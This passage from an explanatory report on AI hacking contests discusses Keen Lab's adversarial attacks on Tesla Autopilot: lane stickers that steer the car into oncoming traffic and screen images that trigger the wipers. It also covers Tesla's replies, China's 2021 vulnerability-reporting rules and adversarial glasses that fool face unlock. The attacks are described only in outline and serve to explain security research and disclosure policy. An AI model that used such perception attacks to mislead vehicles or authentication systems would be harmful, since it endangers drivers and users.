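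Tesla's replies, which Tencent Keen Security Lab published in full, illustrate the difference within a single study. On the steering attack, Tesla said that security updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main flaw before the lab reported this research. Keen Lab agreed that the flaw was fixed, and its paper names the version that fixed it.

Tesla announced no fix for the lane-sticker attack, arguing that it was not a real-world concern because a driver could take over at any time and should be ready to. It called the television in front of the windscreen an unrealistic situation and added that the automatic wiper setting was still in testing. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, the company praised the effort but ruled that the report did not qualify for its bug bounty. Elon Musk called it "solid work", the South China Morning Post reported.

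Tesla's case was stronger on the wipers than on the lanes. Wipers running on a dry windscreen do little harm, but a driver may have only a second or two to notice that the car has steered toward the wrong side of the road. However, FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* cited outside experts who shared Tesla's doubts, considering the attack a safety concern but outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

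The sticker problem could be partly fixed without a perfect network. Keen Lab suggested that a car should ignore a marking if it detects that the marking leads into the oncoming lane, a rule that programmers can write and carmakers can install with an update.

### China's 2021 reporting rules

Since GeekPwn's main AI contests, China has changed the law on how reported flaws are handled. Three government bodies issued the rules in July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, says product makers must patch flaws promptly, publish them reasonably and help users protect themselves. The rules also cover network operators and people who look for flaws, as the law firm Garrigues explains.

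The most contested duty is to report flaws to the state. According to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, a maker must give the authorities details of a flaw within two days of a report, and researchers may not publish details before the maker has had a reasonable chance to release a fix. A flaw that a GEEKCON contestant reports to a Chinese phone maker would therefore reach the government quickly, usually before the phones are patched.

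An Alibaba researcher found a severe flaw in Log4j, widely used open-source software, and privately told its volunteer maintainers in November 2021. The industry ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud subsidiary from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because Alibaba had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. In *Dragon Tails*, Scott, Bracket and colleagues (2022) judged that Alibaba had roughly followed best practice. They could not establish whether the ministry relied on the new rules or on a contract.

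Leaked files from the security company i-Soon mention a request to the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, for unknown flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, another Chinese hacking contest. A researcher who studied the files told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. This evidence does not concern GeekPwn or GEEKCON.

AI contests have so far been less sensitive than other hacking contests. In 2018, as Scott and colleagues note, China stopped its researchers from entering hacking contests abroad, yet TSAIL and two Chinese company teams competed in Las Vegas that August. This may have been acceptable because a Chinese organiser ran the event. The contestants were also altering pictures, so they had no secret software flaws to give away.

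According to the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the 2021 rules remain part of Chinese cybersecurity law. They apply easily to the door lock of 2017 but poorly to a free classifier, because there may be no company responsible for it. RealAI's glasses, which the company demonstrated seven months before the rules took effect, fall in between. A phone is certainly a product, and a regulator could reasonably treat a false unlock as a vulnerability. But the maker could not be sure it had fixed the flaw, since another pattern might still work. It could more easily meet its duty to help users, for instance by advising them not to approve payments with their faces.
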